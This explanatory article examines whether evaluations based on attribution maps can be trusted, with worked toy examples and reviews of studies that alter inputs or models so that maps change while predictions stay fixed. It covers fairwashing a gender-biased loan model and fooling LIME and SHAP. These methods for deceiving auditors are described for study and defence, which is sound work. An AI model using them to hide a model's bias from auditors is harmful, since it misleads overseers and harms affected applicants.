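# Can evaluations based on explanations be trusted when the explanations can be manipulated?

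## What is an explanation-based evaluation, and what does it rest on?

Many machine-learning models, especially neural networks, compute their answers through so many interacting numbers that nobody can tell from the model itself why it gave a particular answer. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply those reasons afterwards. For a single prediction, it most often produces an attribution map, which is a list of numbers, one per input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table), giving how much each feature contributed to the model's output. For images, software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. An explainer is the procedure that computes the map from a model and an input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented an early explainer for deep image classifiers, and researchers have since proposed dozens more.

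People use these maps in evaluations. An evaluation is explanation-based if its verdict on a model or an explainer depends on an explanation.

### A horse and a loan

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers that both did well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. On some horse pictures, the network's attribution map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector map highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and entrants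 of the PASCAL challenge had overlooked this for years.

Lapuschkin's team then cut the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher-vector classifier's support for "horse" weakened markedly, while the network's hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These behavioural tests, which change an input and observe the output without using an explanation, confirmed the suspicion that the map had raised.

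The loan example is invented so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. A lender scores applicants with a weighted sum that starts with a constant, adds 0.04 for every thousand dollars of income, subtracts 0.5 for every missed payment and adds 0.05 for every year at the current address. One applicant earns $50,000, has missed three payments and has lived at the current address for two years. The average applicant earns $65,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the current address for six years. The lender turns the applicant down and, under US rules, must list the "principal reasons", which requires someone to rank the three features.

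### How the main explainers work

Write f for the model's score, x for the input and φᵢ for the number that the explainer assigns to feature i.

The simplest explainer is the gradient, φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes for a small change in feature i. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value, φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

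Both depend on the slope at a single point, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature gets no credit for a rise that it alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline x′ (an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image) to x:

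φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 in the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the feature receives an attribution of 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole rise in f. In general, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Features join one at a time, and each earns the change in the model's expected output when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining:

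φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. For a weighted sum of independent features all this collapses to the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The loan can then be worked by hand:

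| Feature | Gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 0.04 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| Missed payments | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Years at address | 0.05 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

All the columns are correct, but they differ even on whether income helped. The gradient column lists the model's weights and would be the same for every applicant. Gradient times input compares this applicant with someone who has no income, no missed payments and no time at the address. SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, and its entries sum to −1.8, the difference between their scores. Integrated Gradients would match either of the last two columns, depending on the baseline.

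*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, which explains a model using only its inputs and outputs. LIME makes many variants of an input by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output f(z) for each variant z. It then fits a simple linear model g to these outputs by minimising Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the variants, where the weight π(z) shrinks with z's distance from the original input. The coefficients of g are the map. The user sets how quickly the weight shrinks, how the image is divided into patches, and how many features the explanation may contain.

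*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds a heatmap from a late layer of an image network. The layer holds a stack of coarse grids Aᵏ, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps only the positive part, which gives ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ). In the VGG and AlexNet networks, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the picture, so a smooth-looking heatmap may rest on only 196 numbers.

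Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that produced the horse maps, passes the output score f(x) backwards through the network. Each neuron k divides its share Rₖ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied, so neuron i receives Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ, where a is a neuron's activation and w is the weight of the connection. The shares in each layer add up to f(x). In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out that conserving this total guarantees little. They give a rule that conserves it but assigns every input the same sign as the prediction, so no feature can count as evidence against the prediction.

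### Auditing a model, benchmarking an explainer

The horse study used its maps as evidence to audit a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues did the same with a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation picked out words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a protected attribute, such as race or sex, would use a map the same way.

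Benchmarking instead keeps the model fixed and scores the maps that several explainers produce, in order to judge the explainers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven explainers in this way on a classifier of breast MRI scans, using 116 test samples. The classifier was right only 57% of the time. It would fail an audit, but its accuracy matters much less in a benchmark, because a good explainer should represent even a poor model accurately.

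Their main score was a removal-based metric, for which they hid image patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower area means that confidence fell faster. With black patches, an explainer called Gradient Attention Rollout scored slightly better than Grad-CAM, 0.346 to 0.347. With patches set to each image's own minimum intensity, Grad-CAM scored better, 0.323 to 0.327. Those gaps are well within the confidence intervals, so the change in ranking means little. But with black patches, the explainers' scores also barely differed from that of a random ordering, which the team included for comparison. The random ordering scored 0.355, slightly better than one of the real explainers. When the team removed patches from the network's computation altogether, random ordering scored 0.512 and the two leaders scored 0.336.

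Audits often depend on benchmarks, because an auditor has to pick an explainer and will tend to pick one that scored well. An error in a benchmark can therefore affect verdicts about models that the benchmark never included.

### From input to verdict

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write the map as g(f, x), which makes plain that it depends on an explainer g and a model f as well as on the input x. An evaluation adds two more steps:

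input → model → explainer → map → score → verdict

In an audit, a person's reading of the map often replaces the score. The evaluation can change at four points while the model's answers stay the same.

- The input. A slightly different x′ gets nearly the same prediction as x and a visibly different map.
- The model. A second model f′ gives the same answers as f on the data that anyone checks, and the maps differ.
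- The explainer's settings. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with approved applicants instead of all applicants, and that the approved ones average $80,000, 0.8 missed payments and eight years at their address. SHAP now gives −1.2 for income and −1.1 for missed payments, and the principal reason has changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show the same effect with f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients divides the credit equally from a baseline of (0, 0) and gives it all to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0).
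- The score's settings, such as what fills a hidden patch in the MRI benchmark.

Manipulation means changing an explanation, or a score computed from it, without a matching change in how the model behaves on real inputs. It is sometimes deliberate. For example, a company under audit may alter its model to make the explanation look acceptable. Baniecki and Biecek surveyed more than 50 papers on such attacks and on defences against them.

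The same gap between map and behaviour can arise by accident. Two training runs may produce different internal weights but the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that layer-wise relevance propagation can return different maps for two networks that give the same output for every input. An auditor comparing those maps would see a difference in reasoning, even though the networks behave identically and nobody has tampered with them.

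Selective choice falls somewhere between the two. An analyst runs several defensible settings and reports the one with the most welcome result. A lender might do this if it prefers to cite income rather than missed payments. Every number in the report is correct. Controls on who can modify the model would catch some deliberate tampering but not selective choice, because the analyst never modifies the model.

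### Faithful, plausible, stable

An explanation's faithfulness, plausibility and stability are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished these two in 2020, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their distinction and their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input or the model changes slightly. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) define its opposite, sensitivity, and note that a consistent attribution map may still show nothing about which pixels are important to the model's output.

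*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) separates faithfulness from plausibility with a thought experiment. Suppose a system A has an explanation that is both accurate and convincing. If we replace A with a system B that decides differently, but keep the explanation word for word, the explanation is just as convincing as before but is now false.

Simple constructions isolate each property completely:

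- Faithful only. A classifier's score for "horse" equals the brightness of the fainter of two watermarks, at present 0.50 and 0.51. The gradient map correctly puts everything on the first. Brighten the first to 0.52 and the map, again correctly, jumps to the second. No person would accept either watermark as a reason for "horse".
- Plausible only. A program colours in one medically sensible region of a scan, chosen at random on each run, and never consults the model.
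- Stable only. A program marks the top left corner of every image for every model.

Real cases are less clear-cut. A heatmap that covers a tumour may look right even though, as Poolpol and colleagues warn, disturbing that region hardly affects the prediction. A faithful map can be of no clinical use because the model relies on something incidental to the disease. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps fit tightly around the fingers. The tighter maps were less faithful. When the network was given only the region that Grad-CAM++ marked, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average, because it uses the whole hand. Part of that drop may instead occur because a few isolated fingers are an off-manifold input, meaning one unlike any real data, and networks can behave oddly on those.

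Nielsen and colleagues found a similar split in models trained to withstand noise, whose maps looked more sensible to people but were not generally more faithful. Stability can even be a bad sign. Sarpong and Commey recount an experiment on guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, in which the maps looked much the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. The maps cannot have been describing what the network learned, because replacing the weights had erased it.

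### Why there is seldom an answer key

An accuracy test compares a prediction with a known label, but attribution maps rarely have a known correct answer to compare against. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers judge faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Engineers can print every weight in the network, but they have no agreed way to translate millions of weights into one number per feature.

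Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to test explainers by experiment. If a map highlights a watermark, the explainer may be wrong, or it may be correctly showing that the model relies on the watermark. If deleting the highlighted pixels lowers the score, those pixels may have mattered, or the network may handle altered images badly. Every empirical test they could think of mixed these possibilities together, so they instead listed formal properties that an explainer should satisfy.

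The formal properties also do not always settle how to divide credit among features. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Even for a model this simple, there is no fact about which division is right. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, conceded that the preference between the two methods is "somewhat subjective".

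Faithfulness scores have the same problem. Suppose a classifier is certain that a picture shows a horse. Its confidence is 80% when it sees only the source tag and 50% when it sees only the rider, but 90% with the tag removed and 80% with the rider removed. If one explanation names the tag and another names the rider, a test that keeps only the named feature rates the tag explanation higher, while a test that deletes the named feature rates the rider explanation higher. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between any two of three published criteria.

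They argue that the criteria measure different things rather than one fixed quantity. "Accurately represents the model" leaves open what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on the claim, and how to combine the results, and each criterion settles these questions differently. They say an evaluator has to justify these choices by the setting in which the explanation will be used. That seems right for the loan, where it matters whether the applicant wants to know why others did better or what to change before applying again.

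Narrower questions can sometimes be answered. For example, cutting out the source tag settled whether the Fisher-vector classifier relied on it. The experiment could not establish what share of the score to attribute to the tag, which is the kind of number an attribution map contains.

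## How can an attribution map change when the prediction does not?

A model that outputs the larger of its two features, g(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), gives 1.01 at both (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01). The gradient map is (1, 0) at the first point, where only x₁ affects the output, and (0, 1) at the second, where only x₂ does. All the attribution moves from x₁ to x₂, although each feature changes by only 0.01 and the output stays the same.

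Integrated Gradients does no better. x₁ is the larger input all along the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1.01, 1.00), so it gets the full 1.01 and x₂ gets nothing. At (1.00, 1.01) the credit is reversed. The Shapley value with the same baseline hardly changes. Feature x₁ contributes 1.01 if it is added before x₂ and 0.01 if it is added after, which averages to 0.51. The same calculation gives x₂ 0.50, and swapping the inputs only swaps these two values. The size of the jump therefore depends on both the explainer and the model.

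### Why a small step can turn the map

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) explains such jumps geometrically. With two features, the inputs for which a model gives the same output form a curve, like a contour line on a map. With the 150,000 or so numbers in a typical input image, they form a surface with one dimension fewer than that. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point, just as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to the contour line. Changing an input while keeping the output fixed means moving along the surface, and the attribution map changes direction wherever the surface bends. For the max function, the curve for an output of 1.01 has a right-angled corner at (1.01, 1.01), and the two example points lie on either side of it.

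Their theorem limits how far the map can turn:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

Here p and p₀ are two nearby inputs with the same output, and h is the gradient map scaled to length 1, which preserves the relative importance of the pixels. The distance d is measured along the surface. On a folded surface, it can be much longer than the straight line between the inputs, so two images that are almost identical pixel by pixel may still have very different maps. The curvature λ_max is the fastest rate, anywhere in the neighbourhood, at which the perpendicular to the surface turns per unit of distance. Curvature is 0 for a flat plane and 1/r for a sphere of radius r.

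A ReLU network has flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. The theorem therefore covers networks that use softplus, (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)), which is a ReLU with its kink rounded off. A larger β makes the bend sharper. The constant C depends on the network's weights. Since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), replacing the ReLU with softplus smooths the toy model too, and the gradient can be worked out by hand. The outputs at the two points remain equal for every β.

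| Sharpness of the bend | Map at (1.01, 1.00) | Map at (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| β = 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

For β = 100, the greatest curvature is about 71 and the distance along the curve is about 0.0147, so the theorem's upper bound on the change is 1.04. The actual change, with both maps scaled to length 1, is 0.84. The same team proposed smoothing as a repair because of this dependence on β.

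The bound is an upper limit, so high curvature permits a large change in the map but does not guarantee one. The proof covers only the gradient, though Dombrowski and colleagues suspect that something similar holds for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation.

A bend alone is also not enough to reorder the features in a map. Suppose the whole model is a single unit, f = H(w · x), where H is a smooth curve. Its gradient is H′(w · x) · w. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives from this that the map's stability depends on the curvature of H and the size of the weights. But the map is always a multiple of w, so it can grow or shrink but never reorder the features. Reordering requires at least two terms that respond to different features, as in the max function, and deep networks have a great many such terms.

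Image classifiers also have many inputs. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, point out that tiny changes to individual pixels can add up, so the possible effect on the map grows with the number of pixels while each change stays invisible. The same argument explains why imperceptible changes can flip a classifier's prediction. The map can change without the prediction because the two effects mostly depend on different changes to the image. For 1,000 small images from the public CIFAR-10 dataset, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the map fastest was roughly at right angles to the direction that changes the prediction score fastest.

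### Photographs

Dombrowski and colleagues tested how much maps can change in practice, using VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They tested six explainers on 100 photographs each. The explainers were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, and pattern attribution, which adjusts the gradient using patterns learned from data. For each photograph, they picked another at random and looked for a barely visible change to the first that would give it the second one's map.

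Every altered photograph kept its class, and the median distance between the full lists of class probabilities before and after the change was on the order of 0.001. The maps closely resembled their targets. In one example, the map for a photograph of a dog looked like the map for a cat, and in another the map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated". Results for the gradient method were comparable on three other networks.

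The choice of target matters more to an evaluator than the size of the change. These maps looked ordinary, whereas if small alterations could only scramble a map, the result would often look like noise and a careful reader might discard it.

Ghorbani and colleagues had shown a less controlled version of this two years earlier. They tested three explainers, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on a small network, SqueezeNet, using 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. DeepLIFT is a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that compares the network's activations with those for a reference image. Deliberate changes to the photographs pushed the most important pixels out of the top ranks or shifted the map's centre, while the predicted labels stayed the same. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb.

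As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels. For all three explainers, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. But a thousand pixels is only about 2% of an image of the usual size, and small fluctuations easily reshuffle the top ranks of a grainy map. An appendix reports that random noise did not substantially change the maps' overall shape. Scoring maps by their top pixels would therefore show a large change that someone glancing at the heatmaps might barely notice.

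Newer networks have the same problem. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) changed the maps of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16, without access to either network's weights. Confidence in the predicted class mostly moved by less than 5%, a much looser standard for "unchanged" than in the 2019 experiment, and some of the stronger image alterations were visible. The transformer's predictions moved less than the ResNet's, but its maps moved more, so a model with steady predictions does not necessarily have steady maps. In November 2026, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu) still described imperceptible changes that drastically alter Integrated Gradients maps without changing predictions. It proposed a more stable variant and tested it on eleven networks, including transformers.

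### Chest X-rays

A misleading map can do harm in radiology, because radiologists often look at heatmaps when they decide whether to accept a program's finding. For *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (November 2023), Zhang, Chao and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, on frontal chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset. The networks looked for five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and the team tested them on 202 X-rays. They then altered the X-rays slightly to pull the map towards a square in the top right corner, where there is nothing to diagnose.

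The AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it, was 0.88 both before and after, but the maps changed a great deal. The table gives their structural similarity for ResNet-152, where 1 means identical.

| Explainer | Similarity to the original map | Similarity to the corner square |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.93 |
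| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| XRAI | 0.47 | 0.85 |

Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients over regions. Grad-CAM's map resembled the square least but moved furthest from the original, so it is hardly a safe choice. Using several explainers is not a reliable safeguard either, because Zhang and colleagues found that they can give similar explanations of an altered image that are all unfaithful to the model.

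The team also did the reverse, altering X-rays so that the prediction flipped but the map stayed similar. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.05 or less, meaning that the networks ranked almost every pair of patients in the wrong order, while the maps kept a similarity of at least 0.76 to the originals. In one case the predicted probability of atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, dropped from 67.1% to 2% while the maps looked much the same. A reader who checked the maps to catch wrong predictions would have had no warning.

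Zhang and colleagues tested whether two radiologists could spot altered X-rays. After training on 150 labelled pairs, the radiologists viewed 270 pairs, each with one original and one altered image. One radiologist, with 15 years of experience, picked the altered image in 44.8% of pairs, and the other, with two years, in 23.3%. The team concluded that the changes are hard to see and that experience helps. The score of 44.8% fits the first conclusion, since guessing would give about 50%. The score of 23.3% is too far below 50% to be bad luck. If the radiologists had to choose one image from every pair, the less experienced one was probably seeing some difference and mistaking the altered image for the original. The study is therefore good evidence that these radiologists could not identify the altered images, but weaker evidence that the images looked the same to them.

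The team summarised its results with its own measure, the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map, which never exceeded 0.13 when they changed the maps. Because they had held the predictions almost constant, there was hardly any change in them to correlate with changes in the maps, so this figure adds little and the similarity scores are more informative.

### Did the model's behaviour change after all?

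There is a serious objection to calling any of these maps misleading. In the toy model, both gradient maps are correct, because very small changes to the input affect the output only through x₁ at (1.01, 1.00) and only through x₂ at (1.00, 1.01). Ghorbani and colleagues make this point about their own results. They say that the gradient is "doing what it is supposed to do" at both inputs, and that the network is fragile rather than the gradient.

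The objection seems right about the gradient, but evaluators almost never want to know about infinitesimal changes. Someone who reads (1, 0) as "this model relies on x₁" will expect the output to collapse without x₁, yet setting x₁ to zero only lowers the output from 1.01 to 1.00. Each feature is a nearly perfect backup for the other, and neither gradient map shows this. The map correctly describes the effect of infinitesimal changes, and the error comes in when the evaluator takes it as a description of what the model relies on.

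The objection is weaker for guided backpropagation or layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods use their own rules to pass numbers back through the network, and the results do not measure how the output responds to anything in particular. A change in their maps therefore does not necessarily mean that the model's local behaviour has changed to match.

The extent of the change in behaviour also matters. One of Ghorbani's examples is a photograph of a trailer truck, for which an imperceptible alteration moved the map from the truck to a cloud above it. If the network now responds to the cloud only when pixels change by amounts far too small to matter in any real photograph, the model behaves as before on real inputs, and the alteration counts as manipulation. If the network would now also respond to a slightly darker cloud, the new map has revealed a real weakness. We cannot tell these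 cases apart from the map alone. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves a related question open about the graininess of ordinary gradient maps, which may reflect real features of the network or only the limits of the method. For the truck, it would help to test the model's behaviour directly by making realistic changes to the cloud and checking whether the score for "truck" changes.

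### Measuring stability

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) argued that an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant nearby. This is a reasonable requirement for a useful explanation, because an evaluator who looks at one image usually wants to learn something about other images. But it is too strict a requirement for a correct one, since the correct gradient of the max function can change abruptly between nearby points.

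A common measure of stability divides the change in the map by the change in the input, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, and takes the largest value over nearby inputs x′. In the toy example, this ratio is 100 for the gradient and rises to 1,000 for points ten times closer together, so it has no upper limit. The ratio for the Shapley value is 1.

An evaluator can do something similar without much mathematics. They can vary the input in ways that occur in practice, keep the variants for which the model's output stays within a stated tolerance, and check how much the map changes. According to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a 2026 review, baseline noise or a slight movement of an electrode lead can drastically shift an electrocardiogram's heatmap without changing the prediction. A cardiologist who saw only one of those heatmaps could draw the wrong conclusion even if nobody had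 tampered with anything.

The measure of change in an attribution map should match how the map is used. If an auditor's verdict depends on whether a model attends to the lungs or to a marker in the corner of the X-ray, the relevant measure is the share of attribution inside the lungs, not the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels. If the auditor is comparing two models, a difference between their maps means little unless it is larger than the variation in each model's own map under noise.

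Random variation shows how a map usually behaves, but not how much a deliberate change could alter it. The photographs and X-rays above suggest that a deliberate change can make a map show almost anything. How much this matters depends on who supplies the test inputs. An auditor who collects the X-rays independently can mostly focus on ordinary noise, while one who receives them from the company under audit also has to consider that someone may have altered them. Neither auditor is protected if the company altered the model instead.

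## Can two models that give the same answers have different explanations?

They can, as a small example shows. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, describe a bank that scores loan applicants on gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman), income (scaled to run from 0 to 1) and tax paid. The weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the bank approves every positive score, it approves all the men and refuses all the women, because income never adds more than 0.1. This model's gradient map is its list of weights, so an auditor who looked at the map would see the problem at once.

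Suppose everybody pays tax at a flat 40%. Then 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing any decisions. Adding it 1,000 times gives weights of 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000.

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a man with income 0.5 and tax 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Score of a woman with the same income and tax | −0.85 | −0.85 |
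| Gender's share of the total absolute weight | 90% | 0.06% |
| Gender's share of the man's gradient-times-input map | 95% | 0.2% |

The altered model still refuses every woman, but its map makes the decision seem to depend almost entirely on money. The map is correct in a narrow sense, because the score would fall steeply if an applicant's tax rose while their income stayed the same. But no applicant's tax can change that way.

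An auditor could catch the manipulation in this example by noticing the two enormous weights that cancel each other, or by changing the gender on an application, which moves the score by 1.8 in both models. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. With images, an auditor can't find the redundant input by reading through a list of columns.

### What the data leave open

Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the labels on real inputs. This determines how the output varies between real inputs, but its behavior elsewhere depends on the network's design and random starting weights. Tilting a handwritten digit or thickening its strokes leaves it a digit, but most changes to its pixels produce speckle unlike any handwriting. Real images occupy a thin sheet, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. The gradient has a component for every direction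 in that space, including those that lead off the sheet.

The theorem of Anders and colleagues makes this precise. Let D be the number of input features and d the dimension of the data manifold, meaning the number of independent ways in which a real input can vary slightly and stay realistic. Take any model g whose gradient is bounded, and any target map h*. Then a second model g̃ exists such that, for every x on the manifold,

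g̃(x) = g(x) and (1/D) Σ (h̃ᵢ(x) − h*ᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

where h̃ is the map of g̃. The two models have the same training error and the same test error, and the second has nearly any map one likes.

The proof uses coordinates at x in which the first d directions run along the manifold and the other D − d lead off it. Agreement on the data fixes the first d components of the gradient, but the others are free and can be set equal to the target. The error is measured after both maps are rescaled so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. Each fixed component then contributes a squared error of at most 1 and the free ones contribute none, so the average over all D components is at most d/D.

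Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so D is 784. Anders and colleagues approximated the manifold there with 30 directions, which gives a bound of 0.04, or a typical error of at most 0.2 on a scale one unit wide. For the photographs in ImageNet, *MGPO* (2026) cites estimates of d between 26 and 43. Each image has about 150,000 numbers, so the bound drops to 0.0003. In the loan example, d is 2 and D is 3 (treating gender as a number that could vary), so the bound is 0.67, which guarantees almost nothing. The theorem is therefore much more useful for images than for tables with few columns.

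The bound is also looser than it looks. If the target map has 20 bright pixels out of 784 and zeros elsewhere, a blank map already meets the bound, with an error of 0.006. The proof also measures errors in coordinates that follow the manifold, not pixel by pixel. More importantly, the whole off-manifold part of the target can be matched exactly. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, note that a random direction has only about √(d/D) of its length along the manifold. For MNIST that is 0.2, so the off-manifold part would have 98% of the length of a randomly chosen target. A target picked for its meaning isn't random, so whether it would come out legibly has to be tested by experiment.

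### Trained image networks

Anders and colleagues altered networks for MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 to make their explanation maps look like the number 42. The maps reached a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8 on both training and test images. Accuracy on MNIST was 98.97% before the change and at least 98.84% after it. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 92.47% to between 91.53% and 92.08%, depending on the explainer. The altered networks therefore agreed closely with the originals, but not perfectly, so they fall short of the exact agreement between the theorem's two models.

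Heo, Joo and Moon had already shown something similar in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) for three larger ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. After they altered the networks, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and the gradient changed drastically across the validation images, for instance by highlighting the frame of the picture regardless of its content. Accuracy typically fell by about two percentage points, and by three at most. Altering a network to fool one explanation method often changed the maps from the others too.

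When Heo and colleagues tried to swap the maps for "elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both, they mostly succeeded with VGG19 but almost never with DenseNet121. SmoothGrad maps were harder to change, and making the change visually convincing lowered accuracy by about ten points. So even when a theorem shows that a suitable function exists, training may not find it.

Heo and colleagues used DenseNet121 to test whether the altered network had really begun to use different parts of the image, which would make its new maps correct. They disturbed pixels in order of importance and measured the change in the prediction. When they followed the original network's map, both networks' predictions got worse at almost the same rate. Following the altered network's own map did less damage than disturbing pixels in random order. This is decent evidence that the altered network still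 relied on the old regions, although disturbed images are off-manifold, and it is uncertain how networks respond to such inputs.

### Why LIME and SHAP are exposed

LIME and SHAP run the model on inputs that don't correspond to any real person or picture, though they don't use gradients. For tables, LIME creates variants of the input that contain random noise, and the usual SHAP software combines some features from the person whose result is being explained with the remaining features from other people.

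Suppose the man has an income of 0.5, while the average applicant has an income of 0.3 and pays 0.12 in tax. To measure what his income contributes, SHAP may combine it with someone else's tax. The original model outputs 0.95 for this imaginary applicant, and the altered model outputs 80.95. Neither output will affect a loan, but SHAP's map consists of averages of such outputs. Gender accounts for 98% of the map for the original model and 0.6% for the altered one.

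Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this gap on three public data sets about criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German borrowers. They took classifiers that decided purely on race or gender and changed how they behaved on inputs unlike the real data. In two of the data sets, LIME then ranked an irrelevant feature first for every held-out case. In the third, it ranked a harmless loan feature first for 91% of held-out cases. SHAP was more resistant. With one irrelevant decoy feature, the sensitive feature dropped out of first place in 84% to 100% of cases. With two decoys, which the team tried in two of the data sets, it did so in only 67% and 71% of cases.

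The classifiers designed for LIME made the same decision as the biased original on every held-out case, so they clearly show that two models that give the same answers can have different explanations. Those designed for SHAP agreed with the original on 91% of defendants, 80% of borrowers and 75% of communities. They are only partial evidence, because some difference in explanations is to be expected when models disagree on as many as a quarter of real cases.

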